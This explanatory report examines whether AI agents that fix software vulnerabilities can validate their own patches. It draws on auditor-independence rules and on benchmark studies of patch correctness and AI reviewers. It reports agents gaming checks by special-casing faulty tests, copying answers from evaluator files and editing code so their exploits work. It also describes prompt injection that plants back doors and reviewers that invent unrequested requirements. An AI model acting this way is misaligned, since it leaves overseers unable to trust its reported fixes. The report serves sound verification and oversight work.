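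They also found that companies which paid their auditors more for tax services restated their accounts less often. This fits the idea of knowledge spillover, in which knowledge gained in one service helps with another. An accountant who does a company's taxes learns how its transactions are structured and may then spot an error in the accounts. CSET's case for joining diagnosis to repair rests on the same idea. Still, careful companies may buy more tax advice and make fewer mistakes, in which case the advice did not prevent the errors.

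Some findings raise concerns. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange studied Australian audits of distressed companies and found that auditors with higher non-audit fees issued fewer going-concern opinions. These auditors may have been lenient, or they may have known their clients well enough to raise fewer false alarms, as knowledge spillover would predict. Biswas, Griffin and Lont found in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality* that higher non-audit fees reduced the share of going-concern opinions around the time Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Restatements were also higher in that period. Any harm may therefore have been concentrated in the years that led to the law.

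A finding of no measurable harm is also weaker evidence than it sounds. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* notes that the usual measures may be too crude to detect a loss of quality, or that the harm may occur in only a small group of companies. Restatements have a further drawback, because a company restates only after somebody discovers an error. If auditors who designed a system are worse at seeing its faults, some of those faults will never be found, and the company's accounts will appear sound.

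Together, the studies give little reason to believe that ordinary non-audit work corrupts most audits. But they cannot show that section 201 was a mistake, because the Act also created a new audit regulator and made executives certify their accounts, and the effect of the ban is very hard to separate from the effects of those changes.

### Which reasons apply to an AI agent

The rules on independence guard against several problems, some of which apply to AI agents more than others. The fee studies mainly concern financial interest. Training can give an agent a similar incentive, even though it earns nothing and cannot lose a client. Developers train models to complete tasks, and if an automated check decides whether a task is complete, training will favour behaviour that satisfies the check, whether or not it solves the problem. The agents at Cloudflare that edited source code to make their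 exploits work may be an example. The IIA warns that judging human auditors by the number of findings they produce can similarly impair their objectivity. If a company scores an agent by the number of findings it closes, the agent can raise its score by fixing more faults or by closing findings too readily.

DeFond and colleagues thought that the threat of lawsuits and reputational damage kept auditors honest. That threat is also weaker for an AI agent. A lawsuit or a damaged reputation would hurt the agent's vendor or the company that deployed it, and would affect the agent's behaviour only if somebody changed its training, instructions or permissions in response. A vendor that sells both detection and repair also benefits financially when its dashboard shows many closed findings, and it may choose the default tests for closing a finding.

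People are reluctant to admit error partly out of pride and fear of blame, which need not be assumed in a model. But IESBA's list of biases includes two that don't depend on either. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first piece of information, and confirmation bias is giving more weight to evidence that fits an existing belief. An agent that has spent an hour explaining why missing lengths caused the upload fault still has that explanation in its context when it checks the patch, and its conclusion depends on that context. An operator can start a new session in seconds, whereas an internal auditor needs a 12-month wait, but this only helps if the operator doesn't paste the old explanation into the new session. A new session also doesn't reduce any general tendency of a model to favour work in its own style.

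Separation of duties also guards against concealment, which can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Through prompt injection, an attacker could plant instructions in a file the agent reads, telling it to leave a back door in the patch and close the finding. If a second agent must approve the patch, the attacker has to mislead both. But two copies of a model that read the same file may both follow the planted instructions. Separate permissions help most when the approver sees different material from the agent that wrote the patch, or when a person gives final approval.

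The need for outsiders' confidence applies to AI almost unchanged, because that confidence depends on what other people can verify. Raghunandan, one of the researchers who found no link between non-audit fees and going-concern opinions, told FIU BizNews that perceptions of non-audit fees can still influence how shareholders vote on a company's auditor. Customers of a hospital's software supplier could likewise distrust a statement that one agent had found, fixed and cleared a fault, even if the fix was sound. Schneier's complaint about Project Glasswing was partly of this kind. Outsiders' confidence matters less for a tool that nobody outside the company relies on.

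Shared blind spots may be a bigger problem for AI agents than for accountants. IESBA treats colleagues in one firm as a possible source of self-review, even though they have different educations and have worked for different clients. Two copies of a model have the same training and weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. If that training gave the model a wrong belief about how web servers treat a declared length, a new session will start with the same belief. The IESBA code warns of a similar problem with technology: a self-review threat can arise when accountants use a tool built on their own or their employer's knowledge and judgment. Tests that an agent writes for its own patch are such a tool, since they rest on the same understanding as the patch.

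## How a fix can pass its own tests and still be wrong

Tests based on the same misunderstanding as the patch are most harmful when nobody runs any others. A fix is self-validating if the only evidence that it works comes from checks its author chose, wrote or could see. Usually, the agent reruns the finding's proof of concept (PoC) on the patched program and reports the fault as fixed if nothing crashes. But the PoC tests only one route to the fault, so any patch that blocks that route will pass, even if it leaves the cause in place.

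### A wrong constant in mruby

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through CVE-2022-1276, a fault in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler translates source code into simple instructions, which a virtual machine then carries out. When a program calls a function with 14 or fewer arguments, the compiler puts each argument in its own slot. With 15 or more, it should pack them into an array and put the array in a single slot. The virtual machine counts the arguments to determine which layout to read.

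The fault affects certain assignments, such as one that replaces part of a string. A keyword argument and the new value take up two slots, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments. One line of the compiler sets this limit correctly, but a later check in the same function uses 14, so the compiler leaves 13 ordinary arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then counts 15 in all, treats the contents of a slot as an array's address, and reads memory out of bounds.

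The program crashes in the virtual machine, so the crash report points there rather than to the compiler. The mruby developers corrected the compiler's check. An AI agent instead added a guard at the crash site that checks that the slot holds an array before the virtual machine unpacks it. With this patch, the PoC no longer causes a crash.

The guard protects only one of several routines that read arguments. A similar assignment to part of an array goes through another routine and still reads out of bounds. The compiler still fails to pack the arguments, which can produce a wrong answer without a crash. If the first of the 13 arguments is itself an array, the guard accepts it, the virtual machine unpacks it as if it were the whole argument list, and the method computes its result from the wrong values. Once the crash is gone and somebody has closed the finding, nobody has a reason to look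 for those wrong results.

Agents often patch near the crash. Shen and colleagues ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, an older set of 300 repair tasks that tests each patch with a single proof of concept (PoC). The agent passed 97.3 per cent of the tasks, and 81 per cent of its patches changed a function that was running when the program crashed. That is often the right place, but in 92 tasks the developers had fixed the fault elsewhere. In 64 per cent of those, the agent still changed a function that was running at the time of the crash, and its patch passed.

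Some of the high score may also come from memory. About a quarter of the patches that agents wrote for SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' published fixes, compared with 11 per cent when the same models had only the relevant code and no tools.

### PatchBench

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, released in September 2026, to catch patches like the one for mruby. It has 213 tasks from 32 projects written in C and C++. In every task, the correct fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. They moved each fault into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it so that memorised fixes would not work. They also checked each reference fix by hand.

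The agent gets the code, the crash report, the proof of concept and the tools to build and run the program. Afterwards, the researchers run checks that the agent has not seen. For the security check, they use fuzzers to generate other inputs that trigger the same fault, and none of these may still cause a memory error. For the semantic check, they run harmless inputs through both the agent's version and one with the reference fix. The agent's version must produce the same output as the reference version, with no new memory errors. It must also pass every unit test that the reference version passes.

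They tested 11 agents. These six show the pattern (OpenHands is an open-source agent that works with many models, and Atlantis is a purpose-built patching system):

| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes too | Passes all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
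| Atlantis, both models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Averaged over all 11 agents, 83.1 per cent of patches stopped the original crash but only 45.3 per cent passed every check, so judging patches by the original crash alone overstated success by a factor of 1.83. It was also a poor way to rank the agents, since GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks. On 67 of the 213 tasks, every agent failed. Budget was not the obstacle, since raising Codex's from $5 to $25 a task lifted its score only from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent.

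Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check. In 41 of them, it added a local guard near the crash, as in mruby. Other agents stopped crashes by damaging the program. In nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, an agent called Buttercup avoided an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections. In assimp, which loads 3D models, Claude Code rewrote a loop, which stopped the overflow but changed the number of faces returned.

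Comparing outputs caught mistakes that every other check missed. Without it, the average score would have been 8.1 points higher. The researchers read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison, and every one was wrong.

These scores aren't an estimate of how often agents get ordinary repairs wrong, because PatchBench deliberately leaves out faults that can be fixed where the program crashes. A pass doesn't guarantee a correct patch. When the researchers reviewed Codex patches that had passed every check, 7.1 per cent still left part of the fault's cause in place.

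### Patches that only human reviewers rejected

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, provides evidence from a less selective set of faults. Its final had 63 planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, reports the share of patches that passed automatic checks but that experts judged wrong. Shen and colleagues quote a range of 16 to 38 per cent from it. The lower figure is for Atlantis, Team Atlanta's entry. The higher is for Claude Code, which was not a contestant but which *SoK* tested separately with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 53 Claude Code patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, 20 were wrong.

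Two contestants did much worse, with more than two thirds of their patches rejected, mostly because they submitted many bad patches for one or two faults. Another had none rejected, perhaps because it filtered its patches strictly and fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting. It may also have attempted easier faults.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the exercise on the same 63 faults with models available in February: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and Gemini 3 Pro. Team members read all 630 patches. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, about 20 per cent were wrong for the best combination of agent and model, and about 40 per cent for the worst. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between models mean little.

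They then sorted the 145 wrong patches by cause, counting some under more than one heading. The largest group, 55 patches, changed what the program normally did. Thirty-eight treated the symptom, for example by enlarging a buffer when the mistake was an off-by-one calculation. Twenty-eight were in the right place but had too weak a check.

Fifteen more relied on the wrong function or type, and one of these closely resembles the upload fault. Wireshark, a program that inspects network traffic, has a function that returns a packet's declared length, a value an attacker controls. The planted fault used that length to size a memory operation, and many agents kept using it in their patches. The narrow patch for the upload service makes the same mistake if the server still relies on the declared length.

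*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) uses the maintainers' own tests as a stricter check. Developers who fix a fault often add a test that shows how the repaired code should behave. Le and colleagues collected 112 past faults whose fixes came with such tests and hid the tests from the agents. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2 per cent of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only 60.7 per cent.

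One of their examples comes from PHP, where `range()` produces a list of values between two limits. Calling it with a number and an empty list caused a crash. The obvious defensive patch raises an error unless both limits are strings. That stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects valid calls that combine a number with a numeric string, such as `range(9.9, '0')`. The maintainers' new test checks this case. Maintainers' tests can be too strict, though. A patch might fail one because its author made a different but reasonable design choice, so the 60.7 per cent may understate how many patches were acceptable.

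Le and colleagues also tested the effect of showing an agent the PoC, by giving Claude Sonnet 4.0 a PoC in readable source code for 62 faults in Go programs. The share of patches that stopped the crash, which is what the PoC checks, rose from 69.4 to 95.2 per cent. The share that passed the hidden tests rose only about a quarter as much, from 41.9 to 48.4 per cent.

None of these patching studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. On the competition's faults, the share of wrong patches fell from 38 per cent for Claude Code in 2025 to about 20 per cent for the best agents in early 2026. In the tests by Le and colleagues, 44 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.0's crash-stopping patches failed the maintainers' tests, compared with 33 per cent of Opus 4.7's. These error rates are still too high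 for a passing PoC to justify closing a finding.

### The dispute over FLAWED

The password-manager company 1Password produced gloomier and more widely reported figures. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (August 2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recent vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. They chose faults whose official fixes were complicated and too new for the models to have memorised.

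The researchers gave the agent nine prompts for each fault, which described the cause and the right repair with varying accuracy. They also had it work in three modes. In one-shot patching, the agent wrote a patch in a single attempt. In validator-assisted iteration, it could test for the vulnerability and revise the patch. In free-form exploration, it chose how to work. Each model produced 20 patches for every combination of fault, prompt and mode, for a total of 6,480. The researchers discarded 400 attempts in which the agent appeared to have looked up the official fix.

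1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises the other 6,080 patches. Only 26.0 per cent were clean, meaning they removed the vulnerability without otherwise changing the program's behaviour. Another 20.1 per cent removed it but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9 per cent left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both. More than a third of the patches that removed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, user input could reach an unsafe component that evaluates expressions. Both models often filtered certain characters out of the input instead of replacing the component with a restricted one, which was the sound repair.

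31 per cent of patches were clean when the guidance was correct, compared with 15 per cent when it was wrong. A separate fixer depends on the finder's diagnosis, so a bad diagnosis can mislead it. But an agent that does both jobs can be misled by its own bad diagnosis in the same way.

The validator-assisted mode is the most relevant to self-validating fixes, because the fixer could run a check and use the result. The headline rates combine all three modes, so they don't show how much this helped. *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, a reanalysis published in September by the security firm Trail of Bits, comes closer to showing this. It leaves out trials in which agents could not run code or were instructed to apply the wrong fix. Of the 3,067 patches in the remaining trials, 2,634 (86 per cent) blocked the supplied exploit.

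Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking the exploit does not make a repair complete. Agents that received an exploit were told to stop once their patch blocked it, while the graders looked for other ways to reach the fault. Trail of Bits considers this unfair to the agents, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure their ability. But the setup realistically represents a product that closes a finding when the proof-of-concept exploit stops working.

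Most of the firm's other objections are to using the 26 per cent as a general measure. The clean rate ran from 3 per cent on one vulnerability to 60 per cent on another, so the average depends heavily on which six vulnerabilities the researchers picked. Of the data, 22 per cent came from prompts that told agents to apply the wrong fix, and 36 per cent came from trials without any testing. Trail of Bits has an interest in the outcome because it writes AI-assisted patches with OpenAI in a project called Patch the Planet, and the paper criticised one of those patches. The firm concedes that this criticism was correct.

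flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), by Davi Ottenheimer, objects that the paper has no human baseline, so readers cannot tell whether 26 per cent is bad. Ottenheimer also points out that the models graded their own and each other's patches, and that these grades often disagreed with human reviewers. Worse, the official Linux fix that served as the answer key contained an off-by-one error. The models repeated the error in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in only 24.

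Trail of Bits looked at the first fixes that its clients' developers submitted for 2,265 vulnerabilities between 2024 and 2026, and found that 12.5 per cent did not fully resolve the problem. These developers were repairing their own software from detailed reports, and knew that experts would check the result. The faults also differed from those in the AI studies. So people often get fixes wrong too, but we can't tell from this figure whether agents do so more often.

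An agent working under a Trail of Bits engineer wrote a patch for the freenginx web server that missed one vulnerable route and introduced a new crash. The maintainer rejected the patch and wrote a fix that covered every route but introduced the same crash.

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises the paper's scholarship. The paper claims there is very little earlier work on the subject but omits obvious examples, such as Meta's AutoPatchBench. It contains arithmetic errors and a mislabelled diagram, and its "peer review" was a reading by three people from the industry. Hussain, a former Trail of Bits employee, does not offer a better estimate. These failings are a reason to trust the paper less where nobody else has checked its data.

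1Password had promoted the study under the headline that AI-generated patches "still require expert human review". On 26 October it revised the study's web page. It changed the title to one about the quality of the information that models receive, and acknowledged in the text that the chosen constraints may have held the agents back. The main reported rates did not change.

Several findings remain valid despite the criticism. Ottenheimer accepts that models tend to fix the route shown in the PoC and miss a parallel one, since anyone can confirm this by reading the patches. That agrees with the results of Shen and colleagues and of Team Atlanta. The count of 248 repeated errors also remains valid, because the researchers compared the code themselves and did not rely on the graders. Wrong guidance clearly does harm, but how much is uncertain. Ottenheimer quotes the August paper's success rate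 of 65.0 per cent with correct guidance, while the revised page gives 31 per cent, and the two figures may count different prompts or outcomes. The 26 per cent figure is not a sound estimate of how often AI patches succeed in general.

### Fitting the code to the tests

An agent can also pass a test without seriously attempting the repair. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In test-oracle tampering, the agent changes the tests or their expected results. In visible-test overfitting, it tailors its code to the tests it can see. In the upload case, editing a test to accept an 11-megabyte file would be tampering, while refusing only uploads of exactly two gigabytes, the size of the PoC, would be overfitting.

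*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured how often recent Claude models cheat on small programming problems whose tests no correct program can pass. Each problem had either a wrong expected value in one test or two tests that contradicted each other, so any pass meant the model had cheated.

| Model | Cheats | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 | 2.8% |
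| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 | 1.7% |

In every case of cheating, the agent had written special code to satisfy the faulty test and had not left an edited test behind. All the cheating occurred on tasks with a single wrong value, where Sonnet 5.5 cheated 43 per cent of the time. On 60 of these tasks, a one-sentence instruction not to special-case tests cut Sonnet's cheats from 22 to 1, and Sonnet still solved the ordinary versions of the problems as often as before.

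Telling agents not to cheat on tests may not be enough when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gives evidence that cheating arises in groups of agents and spreads among them, even when every agent has been told not to alter tests or special-case their inputs and can stop and report a task as impossible. A company that runs many repair agents from a shared record of past fixes could create similar conditions.

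Security repairs rarely involve tests that somebody has broken on purpose, so these rates don't carry over directly. But a correct fix sometimes has to break an existing test. An old test for the upload service might stream a 12-megabyte photograph without declaring its length and expect the server to accept it. An agent that must fix the fault and keep every test passing cannot honestly do both. It should report the conflict, but it could instead make an exception for the file in the test.

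Forbidding all changes to tests doesn't solve this. Mierczuk and colleagues told their agents not to change existing tests, and Trail of Bits found that 8 per cent of the verdicts on ActiveMQ patches had penalised a behaviour change that the repair was meant to make.

Larger jobs seem to leave more room for overfitting. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between agents' results on tests they can see and on tests held back until the end grows as the task becomes more complex. Agents may also look for the answer itself. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that on hard problems leading models tend to obtain an existing solution instead of working one out. Le and colleagues saw this when a misconfigured system let an agent read the evaluator's files, where it found the official patch and copied it.

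### Which checks the fixer should not control

The fixer still needs some tests it can run as it works. Trail of Bits has published agent instructions that improve on rerunning the proof of concept. The agent must write a check that fails on the vulnerable code and passes on the patched code, then try at least one other route to the same fault. That should catch some careless patches. But the same agent diagnoses the fault and picks the other route, so a mistaken diagnosis can undermine both the patch and the check.

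The fixing agent should not see further crashing inputs until its patch is finished, because it could add a guard for each one without fixing the underlying fault. Fuzzers can generate these inputs from the vulnerable program and the PoC before anyone knows the right fix, and Shen and colleagues fuzzed each fault for only about 20 minutes. When a patch fails, the verifier will usually have to show the agent an input that broke it, so the next attempt must be tested on new hidden inputs.

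Testing with harmless inputs catches patches that stop a crash by breaking something else. Someone other than the fixer should choose the inputs and compare the program's output before and after the patch. PatchBench compares each patch with a known good fix, which a company repairing a new fault does not have. The company can instead compare the patched program with the vulnerable version, as Shen and colleagues suggest, but some of the differences will be improvements. For example, a correct mruby patch changes the results of calls that used to go wrong without crashing. Whoever decides which differences are intended should not rely on the fixer's explanation alone.

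There is little reason to hide the project's existing unit tests from the fixer, since they help it learn what the software is meant to do. The final test run should use a copy that the fixer cannot edit. Le and colleagues restore the affected test files before running the maintainers' tests. If a correct repair requires a different test, the fixer can propose the change and someone else can approve it. Tests that the fixer adds are worth keeping to guard against later mistakes, but they are weak evidence that its own patch is correct.

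All of these checks depend on a description of how the software should behave, and that description needs to come from a source other than the fixer. Even an official fix can mislead, as the Linux example showed. For the upload service, one sentence from the product's owner would be enough: the server accepts any photograph of up to 10 megabytes and refuses anything larger, however the client sends it. A tester who had read only that sentence would have good reason to try a small photograph with no declared length and an oversized one with a false length. The narrow patch refuses the small photograph and may accept the oversized one.

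## Whether a second AI reviewer catches what the first one missed

Having an AI reviewer read each patch and accept or reject it is quicker than writing an independent description and new tests for every fix. The reviewer can be the model that wrote the patch, in the same session or a fresh one, or a different model. Any of them can accept a wrong patch or reject a correct one. A second reviewer adds less the more often it makes mistakes on the same patches as the first.

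### What a second check adds

Suppose agents have written 50 right patches and 50 wrong ones. A check passes 90 per cent of the right patches and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. It accepts 45 right patches and 20 wrong ones, so 31 per cent of the 65 accepted patches are wrong.

Suppose a second check is just as accurate as the first, its mistakes are independent of the first one's, and only patches that pass both are accepted. On average, 8 of the 20 wrong patches and 40.5 of the 45 right ones get through, so the share of accepted patches that are wrong falls from 31 to 16 per cent. If the second check instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it passes the same 65 patches and the share stays at 31 per cent.

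Most pairs of reviewers fall between these extremes. If each reviewer passes a wrong patch with probability *p*, both pass it with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*), where *r* is the correlation between their verdicts: 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always agree. The table uses the same formula for correct patches.

| Correlation between the checks | Wrong patches accepted | Right patches accepted | Wrong share of accepted patches |
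|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 40.5 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 11.6 | 41.9 | 22% |
| 0.6 | 15.2 | 43.2 | 26% |
| 1 | 20.0 | 45.0 | 31% |

Adding more reviewers doesn't help much if they share a blind spot. Suppose 10 of the 50 wrong patches contain a mistake that every reviewer misses, and each reviewer independently passes a quarter of the other 40. One reviewer accepts 20 wrong patches, two reviewers accept 12.5, three accept 10.6, and ten still accept 10. Each extra reviewer also rejects a tenth of the remaining right patches. The share of accepted patches that are wrong drops to 24 per cent with two reviewers and 23 per cent with three, but rises to 36 per cent with ten, because only about 17 right patches are left.

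### The author as reviewer

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how models judge patches they have just written. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on real software issues that a weaker model had failed to fix. Each model rated its patch for correctness in the same reply, in the next turn, or in a new conversation where the user presented the patch. The projects' tests determined which patches were correct.

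Ratings made in a new conversation placed a correct patch above a wrong one 99 per cent of the time. That fell to 92 per cent when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89 per cent when it did so in the same reply. The model that wrote the patches overrated mainly the wrong ones, which a reviewer most needs to catch.

The effect was larger in a security test. The researchers hid comments in the code, disguised as maintainers' notes, with instructions to write something insecure. They kept the patches in which the model had followed the instructions, then asked it whether to approve the pull request. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it reviewed its own work in the same conversation. An attacker who got one instruction into the code would then benefit from both the insecure patch and the lenient review.

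The bias came from the patch's place in the conversation. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch usually changed the average score it gave by less than half a point out of ten. Labels seem to matter more when models judge prose. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that false author labels shifted preference scores by up to 50 percentage points. A model judging prose may rely more on the author's name because it has less to check the text against.

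Reviewing in a fresh session appears to remove most of a model's leniency toward its own patches. In an online post about the study, which shares the title *Self-Attribution Bias*, the researchers report that models in a new conversation rated their own patches about as strictly as other models' patches. Letting the model that wrote the patch reason for longer did not reliably help. A fresh session costs a little more because the model must process the code again, but the increase is small compared with the cost of a human review.

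The bias is easy to miss in testing. When Khullar and colleagues gave a same-session reviewer patches written by another model, the reviewer was right 99 per cent of the time. A company that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of old patches could therefore badly overestimate its accuracy. The experiments used short, simple prompts and models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. A repair agent that has worked for hours and replaced parts of its history with summaries might behave differently.

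### Do checkable tasks explain the conflicting results?

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found no sign that models defend their own work. They had models write texts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters or avoiding commas. A program identified drafts that broke a rule and confirmed that a small edit would fix each one. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new one.

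Across 85 drafts by four mid-tier models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3 per cent of the valid edits and the other models rejected 20.4 per cent. The difference could be due to chance.

The fact that a program can check an answer is little help to a reviewer unless somebody runs the check. Self-preference still appeared with the patches that Khullar and colleagues used, even though a program could check them. In both experiments, a program determined which answer was right, but the reviewer did not see the result. Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports a similar problem in competition mathematics, where every answer is a whole number that a program can grade exactly. Models produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts far more often than they could pick it out.

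The two studies also tested different things, which may explain more of the difference in their results. Guey and Bougault showed the author a specific correction to a simple rule, while Khullar and colleagues asked it to judge a whole patch in which nobody had pointed out a fault. The AI that wrote the narrow upload patch might readily accept that a request declaring one kilobyte can deliver two gigabytes once somebody shows it the request, but it might have rated the patch 9 out of 10 a minute earlier. If so, the author can still respond to counterexamples, as Sion and April propose, but should not decide whether any exist.

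The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. The fresh reviewers in Guey and Bougault's study came from other model families and varied in strictness, rejecting between 9 and 44 per cent of valid edits depending on which family had written the draft. This variation could hide a modest bias in the models that wrote the drafts. The researchers say they can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 percentage points.

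### A different model

Song (2026) compared all three kinds of reviewer in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Separate sessions then planted five errors in each. Song ran 900 reviews and scored them by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its reported errors that match a planted one.

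Claude, which had written the work under review, scored 27.1 per cent when it reviewed in the same session and 28.6 per cent in a fresh one. Asking it to review the work again in the same session lowered its score to 21.7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 32.3 per cent and Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0 per cent. Only the repeated review differed significantly from the fresh session. On code alone, the fresh Claude session scored highest, at 40.7 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for GPT-5.4. The other models did better mainly on tutorials.

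The fresh session helped much less here than in Khullar and colleagues' work. One likely reason is that other sessions had planted the errors, so the author session had no reasoning of its own to defend. The fresh reviewer also did not see the original request, which the author session had seen.

Pairs of reviewers give a better test of overlap. In the first run, when both saw only the finished work, the fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 (57 per cent), while two fresh Claude sessions together found 64 (43 per cent). Independent reviewers with the same individual scores as Claude and GPT-5.4 would have found about 96. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.3 between the errors Claude and GPT-5.4 found. Adding GPT-5.4 therefore caught more errors than adding a second Claude session, but fewer than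 adding an independent reviewer would have.

The improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from its being a different model from the first reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. The automatic scoring was also rough. It could credit a reviewer for naming the right line without identifying the error. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, although many of the Claude reviews were in English. Song could not check the Claude records against the model's raw output.

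In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested reviewers on a task closer to approving a fix. They collected 90 patches that various AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does. The models could read the code, run commands and write their own tests.

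Raising Claude Opus 5.5's effort from low to medium reduced the share of wrong patches it accepted from 67 to 47 per cent, but raising it to high reduced the share only to 45 per cent. At high effort, the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 accepted 49 and 51 per cent.

Adding another Claude model would have helped a little. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. Both accepted the same 21, compared with about 13 if their mistakes had been independent. The correlation between their verdicts was almost 0.6, twice as high as in Song's mixed pair. Models from the same company may share more mistakes than models from different companies, but the two studies differ too much to prove it.

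A second Opus review might have caught nothing new, since none of the verdicts changed when the researchers repeated its high-effort reviews of 20 patches in new sessions. Open-ended searches vary more from run to run. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes a test in which the security firm Aikido had ten models look for 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Pooling three runs of the same model substantially improved coverage for most of the models. Running the same model again may therefore be more useful for finding faults than for approving fixes.

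Some of the overlap between Opus and Haiku may come from how the patches were labelled. The stricter tests come from Django's official fixes, and a model judged that only 6 of the 55 patches labelled wrong clearly failed to do what the issue asked. For 32 others, the issue did not seem to require the behaviour that the test checked, so two reviewers who accept such a patch may both be right. Opus at medium effort accepted only one of the 6 clear failures.

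Shared training probably causes some of the overlap too. Opus could recite many of Django's official fixes from the issue text alone. At medium effort, it accepted 64 per cent of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it could recite in full, and 27 per cent where it could recite only part. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, though the issues in the first group may also have been harder to review.

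Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the tested defect and passed the patch anyway. In these cases, another reviewer would help less than a rule that sends any specific functional concern to someone else for a decision.

Models also differ in strictness. In the patching study that 1Password published, Mierczuk and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed systematically in how they graded their own patches, so they averaged each model's grades for its own patches with the other model's grades for the same patches. One model may be stricter with all patches, so the difference doesn't show that either favoured itself. But if a company lets each model grade its own patches, a higher pass rate may reflect a more lenient grader, even when every grader starts afresh.

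### Reviewers that reject correct code

A strict reviewer can also do damage. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to decide from the text alone, without running any code, whether each program met its requirement.

When asked a plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4o rejected 43 (26 per cent) of the correct programs in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. When the researchers also asked it to explain its answer and fix any fault, it rejected 120 (73 per cent), while the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate rose less, from 26 to 36 per cent. These models are old now, but the result is directly relevant to products that ask for a review and a repair in one prompt, because asking for a fix may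 push the model towards finding something to fix.

Nearly half of the models' reasons for rejecting correct code were claims of faulty logic, often without an input that would show the fault. Another 14 per cent cited requirements the models had made up. For example, a reviewer of the correct upload patch might insist that the server also resize large photographs, which nobody had asked for.

A false rejection wastes some of a person's time, but an agent that automatically acts on it can break working code. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes experiments on 175 Python tasks in which one agent reviewed a patch and another fixed the issues the reviewer raised. The company recommends giving the fixer softer instructions, so that it can skip difficult issues and leave them to people.

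Running code seems to help. Jin and Chen propose testing the original program alongside the reviewer's proposed fix, since a real fault should produce an observable difference between the two. 1Password reports that Anthropic gives similar advice, which is to verify by running the code rather than just inspecting it. The reviewers that Shen, Zhang and Wang tested could run code, and Opus rejected only 2 of 35 correct patches at every level of effort. Newer models and different tasks may account for some of that improvement.

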